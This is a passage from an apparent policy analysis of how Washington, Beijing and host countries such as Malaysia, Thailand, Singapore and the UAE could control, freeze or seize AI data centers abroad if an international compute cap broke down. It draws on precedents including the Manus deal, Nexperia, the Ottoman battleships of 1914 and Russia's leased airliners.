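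But the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress has to decide on mobilization first, and the president then issues the order. A government that wanted to hide a breakout would more likely speak to the company's managers instead. Beijing has regular channels for this, including Communist Party committees inside companies and small state shareholdings. A state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and received one of its three board seats.

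ByteDance could then start the run remotely, and the operator in Malaysia might see only a customer using the chips it had paid for. Beijing is better placed than Washington in this one respect, because a Chinese company would find it harder to refuse an order, and a refusal would be less likely to reach a court.

### Ship the hardware home

Neither country has a law that clearly requires a company to bring its own computers home. BIS can order the return of a shipment it suspects of violating export rules, but this power applies to goods in transit, not to servers already running abroad.

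IEEPA comes closer, because it lets the president "direct and compel" the transfer or transportation of property as well as block it. In 1981 Presidents Carter and Reagan used the act to make American banks transfer frozen Iranian assets as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran, and the Supreme Court upheld the transfers. However, the power covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A server with a foreign tenant or lender might qualify, but one that Microsoft owned outright and used only for its own work probably would not.

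A Chinese order would have almost no legal effect on rented chips. ByteDance doesn't own Aolani's servers, and a Malaysian court would have no reason to treat a Chinese requisition as a transfer of title. Moving the chips to China would also require a US license, so any operator or shipping company that obeyed Beijing would risk American penalties.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

Beijing's newest power is to block certain AI technology from leaving China. The commerce and science ministries' *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (October 16, 2026) proposes adding 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of controlled exports. Companies may not export technologies the catalogue lists as prohibited, and they need a license to export those it lists as restricted, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The ministries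 based the draft on the Foreign Trade Law and the rules on technology trade, not on the Export Control Law.

The draft would restrict the core technology of any large model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the world's ten most capable, according to 荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have at least 2 trillion weights. The outright ban would cover models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class under the Data Security Law, and then used to provide services.

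Technology that companies have already published is exempt, including Kimi K3 and the open version of Qwen. ERNIE 5.0 is not exempt because it is closed, and an unreleased model such as Kimi K4 would not be exempt either, at least until Moonshot published it.

Restricted technology is exported when it moves from China to another country, a ministry spokesperson explained in an interview carried by ifeng (凤凰网). Deploying a restricted model on computers abroad is therefore an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface is not, since the model can stay in China.

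| Activity abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use a restricted model through an app or programming interface | No license |
| Company deploys a restricted model on its own foreign cloud | License, automatic in low-risk cases |
| Company exports technology for a computing center it built and runs abroad | License, automatic in most cases |
| Company deploys a restricted model on another firm's chips | License, with no automatic approval promised |

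The ministry said automatic licenses would basically allow export as soon as a company reported it, according to Xinhua. The examples don't include leased clusters, though the wording allows for other low-risk arrangements. The draft therefore favors sites that Chinese companies own, but American law bars those companies from owning the best Nvidia chips. A lab may be unable to get both Blackwells and an easy Chinese license.

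The draft is less clear about training. When a lab trains a model from scratch in Johor, the run passes 10^26 operations in Malaysia, and the finished weights then move into China rather than out of it. The size test could apply earlier, because a model has all its weights from the start of training and its design probably comes from Beijing. The final text may settle this. If it covers training, Beijing will have a record of its companies' largest foreign runs and the power to stop them, which would help if China wanted to keep to a compute cap.

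Washington, by contrast, has dropped its plan to control exports of model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule, and it removed the export category for weights a month after Beijing published its draft. An American lab can now move its weights to most friendly countries without an export license.

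Public comments on the Chinese draft closed on November 15. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register certain exports and state the recipient, country, technology, purpose and expected value. The requirement covers sales of technology, licenses to use it abroad and changes that put it under foreign control.

The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and Beijing doesn't seem eager to slow its companies down. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites an account linked to state television that told AI companies to carry on with their commercial plans as usual. But officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to a July Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

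### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

Beijing has already given an order to a company that had left China. The start-up Butterfly Effect had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus in March 2025. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. That summer Butterfly Effect became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta acquired the start-up on December 29.

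China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal ten days later, on January 8, 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. On April 27 an office of the National Development and Reform Commission, the top planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and required the parties to withdraw from it. The one-line statement did not name Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) noted.

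The order also did not name a company on the other side of the deal. The law firm O'Melveny observes that it referred to the Manus "project", as if to stress that the Chinese authorities were concerned with the Chinese business behind the Singapore company. The order gave no reasons. It was probably based on 2021 measures on security reviews of foreign investment, and *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) says this was likely the first publicly reported use of those measures to prohibit a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector.

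The companies complied with the order. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase out their use of Manus, while the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan (2026), *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August, about three and a half months after the order, Manus announced that it was independent again. It also told some users that it would delete the data they had created since the acquisition, citing regulatory requirements in parts of the world it did not name.

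Beijing did not need a Singaporean court for this. Meta had reason to cooperate, since it earned about $18 billion in 2024 from customers in China, mostly companies advertising to foreigners. The start-up's founders were Chinese, and it had spent much of its history in China. Beijing could do this to a start-up that had moved its headquarters and core staff out of the country, so ByteDance, which is still based in Beijing, could hardly expect to resist.

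The case is weaker evidence about whether Beijing could control a training run abroad. Beijing ordered the companies to undo a purchase, and it never had to direct the work of a data center or take control of a building or a chip. The unwinding also took almost three times as long as ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would need for a run of 10^26 operations, and returning the shares could not erase what Meta's engineers had learned about the product.

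New State Council rules that took effect on July 1, 2026, made this power more explicit. They give authorities a legal basis to unwind completed foreign deals on security grounds, according to the Thai newspaper The Nation. GMT8 Press' *China’s New Outbound Investment Rules Signal a Harder Line on AI* adds that the rules bar companies from transferring restricted technology indirectly, by posting staff abroad or giving technical guidance and training. Trips like the one engineers made to Malaysia in 2025, carrying drives full of training data, might now require permission.

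### Subsidiaries, landlords and foreign courts

Companies usually hold foreign data centers through local subsidiaries. A parent can appoint new directors, but the subsidiary is a separate legal person, and local courts can overrule its owner. In 1965 the US Treasury told Fruehauf, a Detroit trailer maker, to stop its French subsidiary from completing an order because the trailers were going to China. Fruehauf owned two-thirds of the subsidiary. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, and the court appointed an administrator to run the company for three months and complete the contract. The Treasury did not pursue the matter because Fruehauf no longer controlled the subsidiary.

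A branch, which is legally part of the parent, can face the same conflict. When President Reagan froze Libyan assets in 1986 under IEEPA, the New York bank Bankers Trust refused to pay out a Libyan bank's dollar deposits in London. In 1987 the English High Court held that English law governed the London account and ordered Bankers Trust to pay about $292 million. Washington then licensed the payment.

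Some governments have written such resistance into law. The European Union's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies, including subsidiaries of American firms, to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to protect non-personal data held in the EU from foreign government access that would conflict with European law, and model weights would often count as such data. China adopted its own blocking rules in 2021. When these laws conflict with a foreign government's orders, many companies obey whichever government can hurt them more.

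The nationality of staff also limits what either government can order. The Export Control Reform Act lets Washington restrict what American citizens anywhere in the world do to support certain weapons programs and foreign military or intelligence services. BIS used such controls in October 2022 to bar Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip plants, and American suppliers withdrew employees within days. A Malaysian technician has no such duty to Washington or Beijing, and can go to jail for breaking Malaysian law.

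A company's position in the building decides how much of an order it can carry out:

| Order | Owns and runs the site | Owns chips in a leased building | Rents the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop serving a customer | Yes, within minutes | Yes, within minutes | Only its own customers |
| Hand over data or weights | All files it can decrypt | All files it can decrypt | Its own files |
| Run a job | Yes, after clearing other work | Yes, while the landlord supplies power | Yes, until the operator locks it out |
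| Ship hardware home | Yes, if the host's customs agree | The landlord must also let it in | No |

American hyperscalers are mostly in the first two columns. Chinese labs are in the third column for their best chips, although Alibaba and TikTok also have their own foreign sites.

### Which state has more power

Washington has more power than Beijing over the chips its companies use abroad. American companies own or operate most of the chips they use there, so they can carry out nearly any instruction from headquarters until the host government intervenes. Washington has weaker legal authority to force an unwilling company to train a model, but that matters only if no American company is willing.

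Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington has over its own, and could probably start a run on rented chips faster and more quietly. But finishing it would depend on an operator that Beijing doesn't control and on chips that remain subject to US law wherever they are. Nearly all the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is probably subject to US export law. Beijing has no comparable power over the larger stock of compute that American companies own outside the United States.

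## Host states choosing between Washington and Beijing

Any order from Washington or Beijing to a foreign data center also involves the host government, which controls the land and the electricity. Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore have tried to keep American chips coming without turning away Chinese business, while the United Arab Emirates has mostly sided with Washington on AI. If a compute cap broke down and a host government hesitated, the delay would help whichever country was training the forbidden model there, because the chips would keep running while officials decided what to do.

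### Malaysia's chip permit and trade agreement

In June 2025, after the Wall Street Journal's story about Chinese engineers carrying training data to Malaysia, the Malaysian trade ministry began checking whether anyone had broken the law. The ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centers were "free to make their own commercial decisions" (Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports*, 2025). It also offered to help any government monitor trade in goods under that government's export controls.

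On July 14 the ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips. It used a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010 that covers goods not on Malaysia's control list. The rule targets smuggling, so a Chinese lab could still rent chips that stayed in Johor. It took effect 26 days after the ministry's first statement. In that time, ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster could complete 70% of a run of 10^26 operations.

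Malaysia made a much broader promise in the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), which President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed that October. Article 5.2 commits Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies don't undermine them. It also calls for cooperation to restrict Malaysians' dealings with companies on the US Entity List, which now includes Megaspeed. On a plain reading, the commitment to align would cover the November 2026 rule on remote access, although Malaysia could argue that it covers only controls in force at signing.

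Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, reads the article more narrowly. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) describes the article as cooperation on sensitive goods and says any implementation remains subject to Malaysian law. The article does leave implementation to Malaysia's "domestic regulatory process", but that phrase concerns how Malaysia aligns its rules and doesn't clearly let it decline to align them.

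The agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments certify that they have completed their legal procedures. Malaysia had not ratified it by July 2026, when the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, promised to consult members of parliament before any decision, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). In late November he was still trying to hold Washington to the agreement's 19% tariff rate.

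Johari first responded to the November rule by saying that data center operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to clarify how the rule treats data center services for third parties (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). He was speaking from Shenzhen (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

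Anwar gave a firmer answer in parliament on December 1. He accepted an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but rejected any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents this as his response to the November rule, but that rule is about chips going into data centers. His answer left open whether Malaysia would help stop a Chinese lab from renting those chips.

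### Thailand's approval of TikTok's project

Thailand approved 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) of TikTok digital infrastructure in 2026, more than six times the size of a TikTok data-hosting project it had approved in January 2025. The approval lets TikTok's parent, ByteDance, add servers, but US law still bars ByteDance from owning Nvidia's best chips. Much of the equipment may only store and deliver videos. Yicai Global reports that the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have also opened AI service zones in Thailand.

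Thai officials played down the November rule. A commerce ministry spokesman stressed that it required licenses and was not a ban. Bangkokbiznews reported the commerce minister, Suphajee Suthumpun, as saying that Thailand got only 0.7% of its imported chips from the United States, though the same article also gives the share as 6–7%. Neither figure is a good measure of Thailand's exposure, because most Nvidia servers come from factories outside the United States and the rule covers those shipments too.

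Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) reports that the central bank was similarly calm. The Thailand Development Research Institute, a think tank, was more worried. According to Bangkokbiznews' *'TDRI' ชี้สหรัฐยกระดับคุมส่งออกชิป* (2026), it said the rule could disrupt data center projects worth 750 billion baht, and that the risk depended partly on how closely each project was tied to Chinese companies.

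Santitarn Sathirathai, an assistant minister at the finance ministry, compared the new checks to a bank verifying its customers. He said Thailand also needed to know who owned each data center and whom it served, which suggests the government doesn't fully know now. Posttoday's *สันติธาร ชี้สหรัฐคุมชิป AI* (2026) also covers the joint statement that Trump and the Thai prime minister signed on November 17, a day after the rule's release. The statement confirmed the substance of a trade agreement, but the two sides still have to write the legal text and the Thai parliament has to consider it.

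### Singapore's fraud cases and Pax Silica

Singapore prosecutes violations of its own laws but has said it isn't obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. In early 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The government said the servers had gone on to Malaysia and that it didn't know their final destination. Fortune reported that local media had linked the cases to the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Singapore's police have also been investigating Megaspeed.

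Fraud law would be of little use against a Chinese lab that signed a lease in its own name, paid its bills, and later trained a model above a treaty limit, because the lab would have deceived nobody. Singapore would need a new law that made the training itself an offense.

Singapore matters partly because so many chip sales go through it. About 22% of Nvidia's revenue is billed there, but customers send more than 99% of the equipment elsewhere, according to the Chinese magazine Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026). Singaporean police could therefore search few of the buildings that hold the chips, but they could obtain contracts, bank records and the names of company directors, which could be more useful to an inspector trying to work out whose chips they are.

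In December 2025 Singapore was among the first countries to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centers. The declaration isn't binding, and membership didn't keep Singapore off the November list of five countries that need chip licenses. The government said it was reviewing the rule with American officials and did not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) also quotes Thailand's vice minister for commerce, who said her country did not want to become a hub for sending chips on to China.

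### The UAE's ties to both powers

The UAE hosts American troops, and Washington named it a major defense partner in 2024. But China is the UAE's largest trading partner, and the two countries' air forces have trained together in Xinjiang. The UAE also joined BRICS, which includes China and Russia, in 2024.

The two relationships came into conflict in 2021, when American officials suspected that a Chinese company was building a military facility at a port near Abu Dhabi. The UAE said it did not believe the site was military, but it stopped the work. G42's later break with Chinese companies was similar. In both cases, the UAE gave up a particular Chinese connection when Washington objected strongly, but continued to trade with China.

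The UAE also signed the Pax Silica declaration, in January 2026, and has received much better treatment than Singapore. It isn't one of the five license countries in the November rule, and its approved companies can import advanced chips without a license. The rule's limits on serving Chinese companies apply there too, but Abu Dhabi had less reason to object than the Southeast Asian governments did, because G42 had already promised to keep Chinese users out.

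### Penalties and pressure from both powers

The Commerce Department will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" of the November rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists four possible consequences: restrictions on imports from the country, new license requirements for advanced chips, a lower status in the US export-control system, and action against the companies or people involved. Those companies could go on the Entity List or face a temporary ban on American exports. The rule's summary does not specify how much evasion a government would have to overlook before facing these consequences.

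Penalties on companies are the most familiar kind. BIS added Singapore-based companies to the Entity List in January 2025, alongside two rules on Chinese access to chips, and added Megaspeed in November 2026. The threat of new chip license requirements would probably worry the UAE most, because its current terms are the most favorable. Malaysia already needs licenses for many shipments, so it has more to fear from import restrictions than from new licenses.

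Tariffs already give Washington leverage over Malaysia. In November the US trade representative's office concluded that 14 economies had unfair excess manufacturing capacity (USTR 2026). It proposed a tariff of 18% to 25% for Malaysia, and Johari has until early 2027 to negotiate a lower rate, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026). The trade agreement may not help him much, since its Article 7.4 lets either country add tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices.

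Malaysia exported goods worth 198.65 billion ringgit to the United States in 2024, according to MITI. If the tariff on all of them rose from 19% to 25%, duties would increase by about 12 billion ringgit a year, or $2.6 billion at that year's exchange rate. Exemptions for some goods would make the increase smaller. American importers would pay the duties, but Malaysian factories would lose orders.

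Withholding chips may be the fastest way to put pressure on host states. In early December, Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments and Test Thailand’s Data Center Boom* (2026) also reported Nvidia's halt to server shipments, which apparently came before Washington had penalized any host country.

Beijing's pressure depends more on trade and investment. China is the largest trading partner of Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, and Chinese companies rent or back much of Southeast Asia's data center capacity. In April 2025, China's commerce ministry warned that it would retaliate against countries that made deals with Washington at China's expense, and it later raised grave concerns about Malaysia's agreement with Washington.

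China can't yet replace the chips that Washington might withhold. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend units, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day. But *US AI chip rules for 5 countries* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) quotes an industry source as saying that Chinese cloud companies in Thailand may switch to Chinese chips as American ones become harder to get. If they did, Washington could no longer threaten to cut off their chip supply.

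| Host | Washington's main pressure | Beijing's main pressure | What the host controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Tariffs, chip licenses | Trade, Chinese tenants | Large sites in Johor |
| Thailand | Unfinished trade agreement, chip licenses | Trade, TikTok's project | Investment approvals, sites |
| Singapore | Chip licenses, company blacklisting | Trade, Chinese companies' regional offices | Contracts and company records |
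| UAE | License-free chips, military protection | Trade | Gulf campuses, capital |

### What physical control gives a host

Governments have the most influence over a data center before construction, when they can refuse land, power or water. Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and much of the demand moved across the strait to Johor. Companies had contracted for less than 400 megawatts of data center capacity in Johor at the end of 2023 and have since contracted for more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to a survey cited by Caijing. At the density of OpenAI's Texas campus, 2.3 gigawatts could support the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, twice ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute Chinese companies rent abroad. But much of the Johor capacity hasn't been built, and some is for computing other than AI.

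After a data center is built, the host state still controls the building and its power supply. The economist Raymond Vernon argued that foreign investors lose bargaining power once they have paid for assets they cannot move, which he called the obsolescing bargain. The theory applies less well to AI chips because they soon need replacing. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, a host that received no new ones would lose three-quarters of its share within two years.

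Two years is a long time in a breakout, however, because a training run can finish in weeks or months. During the run, the chips already installed matter more than the next shipment. The host therefore has the most leverage over the state training the model when the host's own decision is most urgent.

To use that leverage, a host state needs current records of where the chips are, so that it can send police to the right address. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. Ang reports that they found empty server racks, which suggested that the missing chips had never been there.

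### Whether hosts prefer to hedge

Political scientists say a small state is hedging when it follows policies that offset one another to limit the harm if either great power wins or turns against it. In a 2008 article on how smaller states responded to China's rise, Cheng-Chwee Kuik used Malaysia and Singapore as his main cases. When Singapore's ISEAS institute asked Southeast Asian experts and officials which power they would side with if forced to choose, 50.5% chose China in 2024 and 52.3% chose the United States in 2025.

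Malaysia is the clearest example of a host state avoiding a choice between Washington and Beijing. It restricts chip exports but allows rentals, and it has signed but not ratified its agreement with the United States. Its leaders tell companies to obey American rules on American chips but refuse to exclude Chinese investors. Thailand has also tried to satisfy both sides. In the same year, it approved TikTok's project and then promised Washington that it would scrutinize data centers more closely.

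Singapore is harder to classify. It joined an American-led group and prosecutes people who lie to American suppliers, but its laws apply to companies of every nationality. It may be hedging, or it may just want to protect its reputation for reliable courts. In a crisis, a hedging government might look for a way to avoid enforcing an unpopular order, while one protecting its courts' reputation would enforce whatever its law required.

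The UAE is the strongest counterexample to the idea that host states avoid choosing. The Emirati AI company G42 sided with Washington when it gave up Chinese equipment and investments in return for American chips. But the UAE chose a side in only one industry and kept its trade with China, so the country as a whole still hedges. The four cases suggest that a host will pick a side on AI if it gets enough in return and can tolerate the losses elsewhere.

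Some governments that appear to be hedging between Washington and Beijing may also not know who uses their data centers. Without that knowledge, they can't be carefully balancing those users against one another. With better customer records, ministers would have to make decisions that they can now avoid.

The November rule may also leave host states less room to balance between Washington and Beijing. If American companies end up with more of the region's new compute, most of the best chips in Malaysia or Thailand could belong to companies under direct American control, even if those countries' governments never sided with Washington.

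### A host's options under a cap

The rest of this comparison is analysis. Suppose a state trains a forbidden model on 90,000 H100e in Malaysia, using 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take 184 days without interruption. If the host locks the lab out, the lab keeps its progress but needs 30 days to move the run home, where a Chinese lab would use 30,000 H100e and an American lab 90,000. The table counts training days from the start of the run, so preparation would add to every figure.

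| Host's choice | Chinese run finishes | American run finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Day 184 | Day 184 |
| Enforce for Washington from day 30 | Day 521 | Day 184 |
| Enforce for Beijing from day 30 | Day 184 | Day 214 |
| Admit inspectors for both, lock out on day 14 | Day 553 | Day 214 |
| Freeze all the chips on day 30 for 60 days | Day 244 | Day 214 |
| Sell the state a second cluster of equal size | Day 111 | Day 111 |

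The two columns differ only because they assume different amounts of compute at home. If China could gather 90,000 suitable H100e, its run would also finish on day 214 after a lockout. A host could hardly delay an open American breakout by more than the 30 days the move takes, though the move could expose a secret breakout.

**Enforcing the cap for one side** would be easiest for the UAE, which already keeps Chinese users out at Washington's request, but it would provide no protection against a breakout by the favored power. Beijing would have good reason to reject a cap under which only American officials oversaw Gulf sites.

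**Admitting inspectors for both Washington and Beijing** would suit a hedging government much better, at least while the cap was working. Both would have agreed to it, so the host would offend neither. Malaysia's 2025 offer to help any government monitor sensitive goods is a modest precedent. But inspectors can only report what they find. The figures in the table assume that they detect the run within two weeks and that the host acts the same day. Acting that quickly would require an agreed procedure and probably a standing court order.

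**A neutral freeze** is the obvious choice for a government that cannot tell who is lying. A short freeze delays the run only for as long as the freeze lasts. Under these assumptions, a Chinese lab would do better to wait than to move home if it expected the freeze to last less than about 11 months. A long freeze would be more effective, but it would also cut off computing for banks, hospitals and other lawful customers. The host could limit the damage by freezing only large clusters and letting small ones continue to serve users.

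**Selling to the highest bidder** is the only option that speeds up a breakout. A second cluster would halve the training time if the two worked together perfectly. Day 111 assumes that the clusters lose 17% of their speed waiting for data over long-distance links. Renting the extra cluster for the run would cost $0.7 billion to $1 billion at late-2026 prices.

Malaysia would be unwise to accept that price, since a six-point tariff increase alone could add $2.6 billion a year in duties on its exports. The UAE doesn't need the money. A bidder would have to offer something more valuable, such as military protection or a share in the finished model, and the host would have to believe that the bidder would still keep its promise after the crisis. But a private data center owner facing bankruptcy might accept ordinary rent, so a host that wanted to keep its chips out of an auction would also have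 to control large leases.

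## Seizing chips abroad or bringing them home

A host government that can lock out a customer could also seize the chips and run them itself, and the owner's home state might try to ship them back before that happens. A host with skilled engineers could have a seized cluster working within weeks, but a rival that doesn't control the building can usually only disable the chips. Shipping 36,000 chips home would take between five weeks and four and a half months. If the chips stayed where they are, a lab could do most of a training run in that time.

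### Two Ottoman battleships, 1914

In the summer of 1914, British shipyards were finishing two battleships for the Ottoman Empire, the Reşadiye at Vickers and the Sultan Osman-ı Evvel at Armstrong. Brazil had ordered the second ship and then sold it to the Ottomans. Britain seized the Reşadiye on July 31 and had taken over the Sultan Osman-ı Evvel by August 3, the day before Britain entered the First World War.

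The Royal Navy commissioned the Sultan Osman as HMS Agincourt on August 7. The Reşadiye became HMS Erin, and both ships fought at Jutland in 1916. Britain could use them so soon because it had trained crews, and the firms that had built the ships could repair and supply them. The Ottomans never got their money back, since Turkey gave up its claim in the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne. The seizure outraged the Ottoman public, and Germany won favor by handing over two warships of its own. The Ottomans entered the war on Germany's side that autumn, although their government had already signed a secret alliance with Germany on August 2.

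The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 dealt with such seizures in Article XVII, which said that a power at war "shall not use as a vessel of war" any warship that its yards were building for another power, or had built but not delivered. Article XXII let a party at war suspend most of its obligations, but not this one (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

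Article XVII lets a country keep the ships but limits how it can use them. Under the same rule, Britain could have kept the two battleships in port to deny them to the Ottomans, but it could not have sent them to Jutland. A compute treaty could similarly let a host switch off foreign companies' chips but bar it from training on them, even after the cap had collapsed. The host would have to sign, and the wording would need to cover chips already installed and in use. Nobody knows whether Article XVII would have held in a war, because the treaty expired at the end of 1936. When war came in September 1939, Britain took over six destroyers that its yards were building for Brazil.

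### Russia's leased airliners, 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western sanctions forced leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines, and the leasing companies asked for their aircraft back. Russian airlines were operating 1,160 passenger aircraft that April, about 700 of them leased from foreign companies, according to Butcher's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), an English High Court judgment. Russia's transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, later said that the lessors had demanded 595 planes and that Russia had lost 75. About a quarter of the 75 had been abroad for maintenance.

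Russia kept the rest of the planes by forbidding airlines to take them out of the country. The court found that a government order had restrained the aircraft from March 5, and it treated them as lost on March 10, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, which represented one of the lessors. Russian authorities also entered the planes in the national register. KBRA's *Seized but Not Lost* values the assets Russia kept at about $10 billion. Savelyev denied that Russia had expropriated anything, since the airlines were still paying rent in rubles into special accounts at the central bank. The airline S7 did return two Boeing 737 MAX jets, which could not legally fly in Russia anyway, but it took eight months.

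Russian airlines could use the planes immediately because they already had the pilots, mechanics and routes, but parts were the long-term problem. In September 2022, President Vladimir Putin wondered aloud whether the planes would fly for another one, two or three years, while a government plan expected at least 70% of the foreign fleet to last until the end of 2025. A similar decline in a seized cluster would hardly matter to a government that needed it for six months.

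Most of what the owners got back was money. AerCap, an Irish leasing company, received $1.30 billion in 2023 from settlements with Russian airlines and a Russian insurer. In June 2025 the High Court ruled that the lessors' war-risk insurers had to pay, and AerCap collected about $1.5 billion in insurance proceeds that year. By February 2026 it had recovered $3.0 billion in total, more than it had originally set aside for the loss, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AerCap more than recovered its aviation loss* (2026). In the first half of 2026, a Russian airline and its insurer paid $28 million for two stranded planes (The Currency's *From Russia with love* (2026)).

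The insurers are still disputing who must pay. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal let three of them challenge the judgment, including its finding that the planes were a total loss (7KBW, *War risks insurers permission to appeal*). In May, two of the three, Chubb and Fidelis, lost a separate attempt to recover about $340 million (Corry (2026), *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*). Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* describes another trial, about policies that the airlines themselves had arranged.

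Data center owners could buy insurance against a similar loss, but it might be expensive. The insurers in the 2025 case calculated that $100 million of cover specifically against failing to get a plane back would have cost AerCap $900,000 a year. At that rate, insuring the $2.5 billion of hardware in ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would cost $22.5 million a year. A payout would compensate the owner, but the host could still use the chips.

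### Nexperia, 2025

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, paid more than 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) for it between 2018 and 2020. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952 for the first time. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). It also barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business and staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

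A few days later, an Amsterdam court acted at the request of Nexperia board members. It suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under a trustee. The remaining share lets Wingtech's holding company attend shareholder meetings. The government and the court both say the minister's order and the court's measures were independent of each other (Rechtspraak's *Ruling Nexperia Enterprise Chamber*).

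The Netherlands took control of decisions at Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen, but the company packaged most of its chips in Dongguan, in southern China. China imposed export controls on Nexperia's Chinese sites, and carmakers ran short of chips. The Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19, after seven weeks, and called the suspension a constructive step in response to China's measures to restore supply (Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025)). CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026) reports that car companies have since found ways around the shortage.

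Nexperia remains split. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation and upheld Zhang's suspension (Reuters' *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia* (2026)). In May Wingtech sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and to regain control of the company, and the court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets (Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026)). Nexperia then sued Wingtech in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)). It alleges that Wingtech and others built a separate supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects the allegation (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026)).

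On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims and stop obstructing Nexperia, with fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). The court-appointed managers say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries in practice, and Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Wingtech's own revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026.

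For AI compute, the case shows the risk of seizing a company instead of the building that holds its chips. If Singapore took control of a neocloud's headquarters, it would gain contracts, passwords and voting rights, but the chips would still be in Johor, where Malaysian police could control who entered the data center.

### Compensation, security and countermeasures

International law generally allows a state to expropriate foreign property if it acts for a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process and pays compensation. Malaysia's constitution also requires adequate compensation when the state takes or uses property. A host could therefore requisition a data center lawfully if it paid for it.

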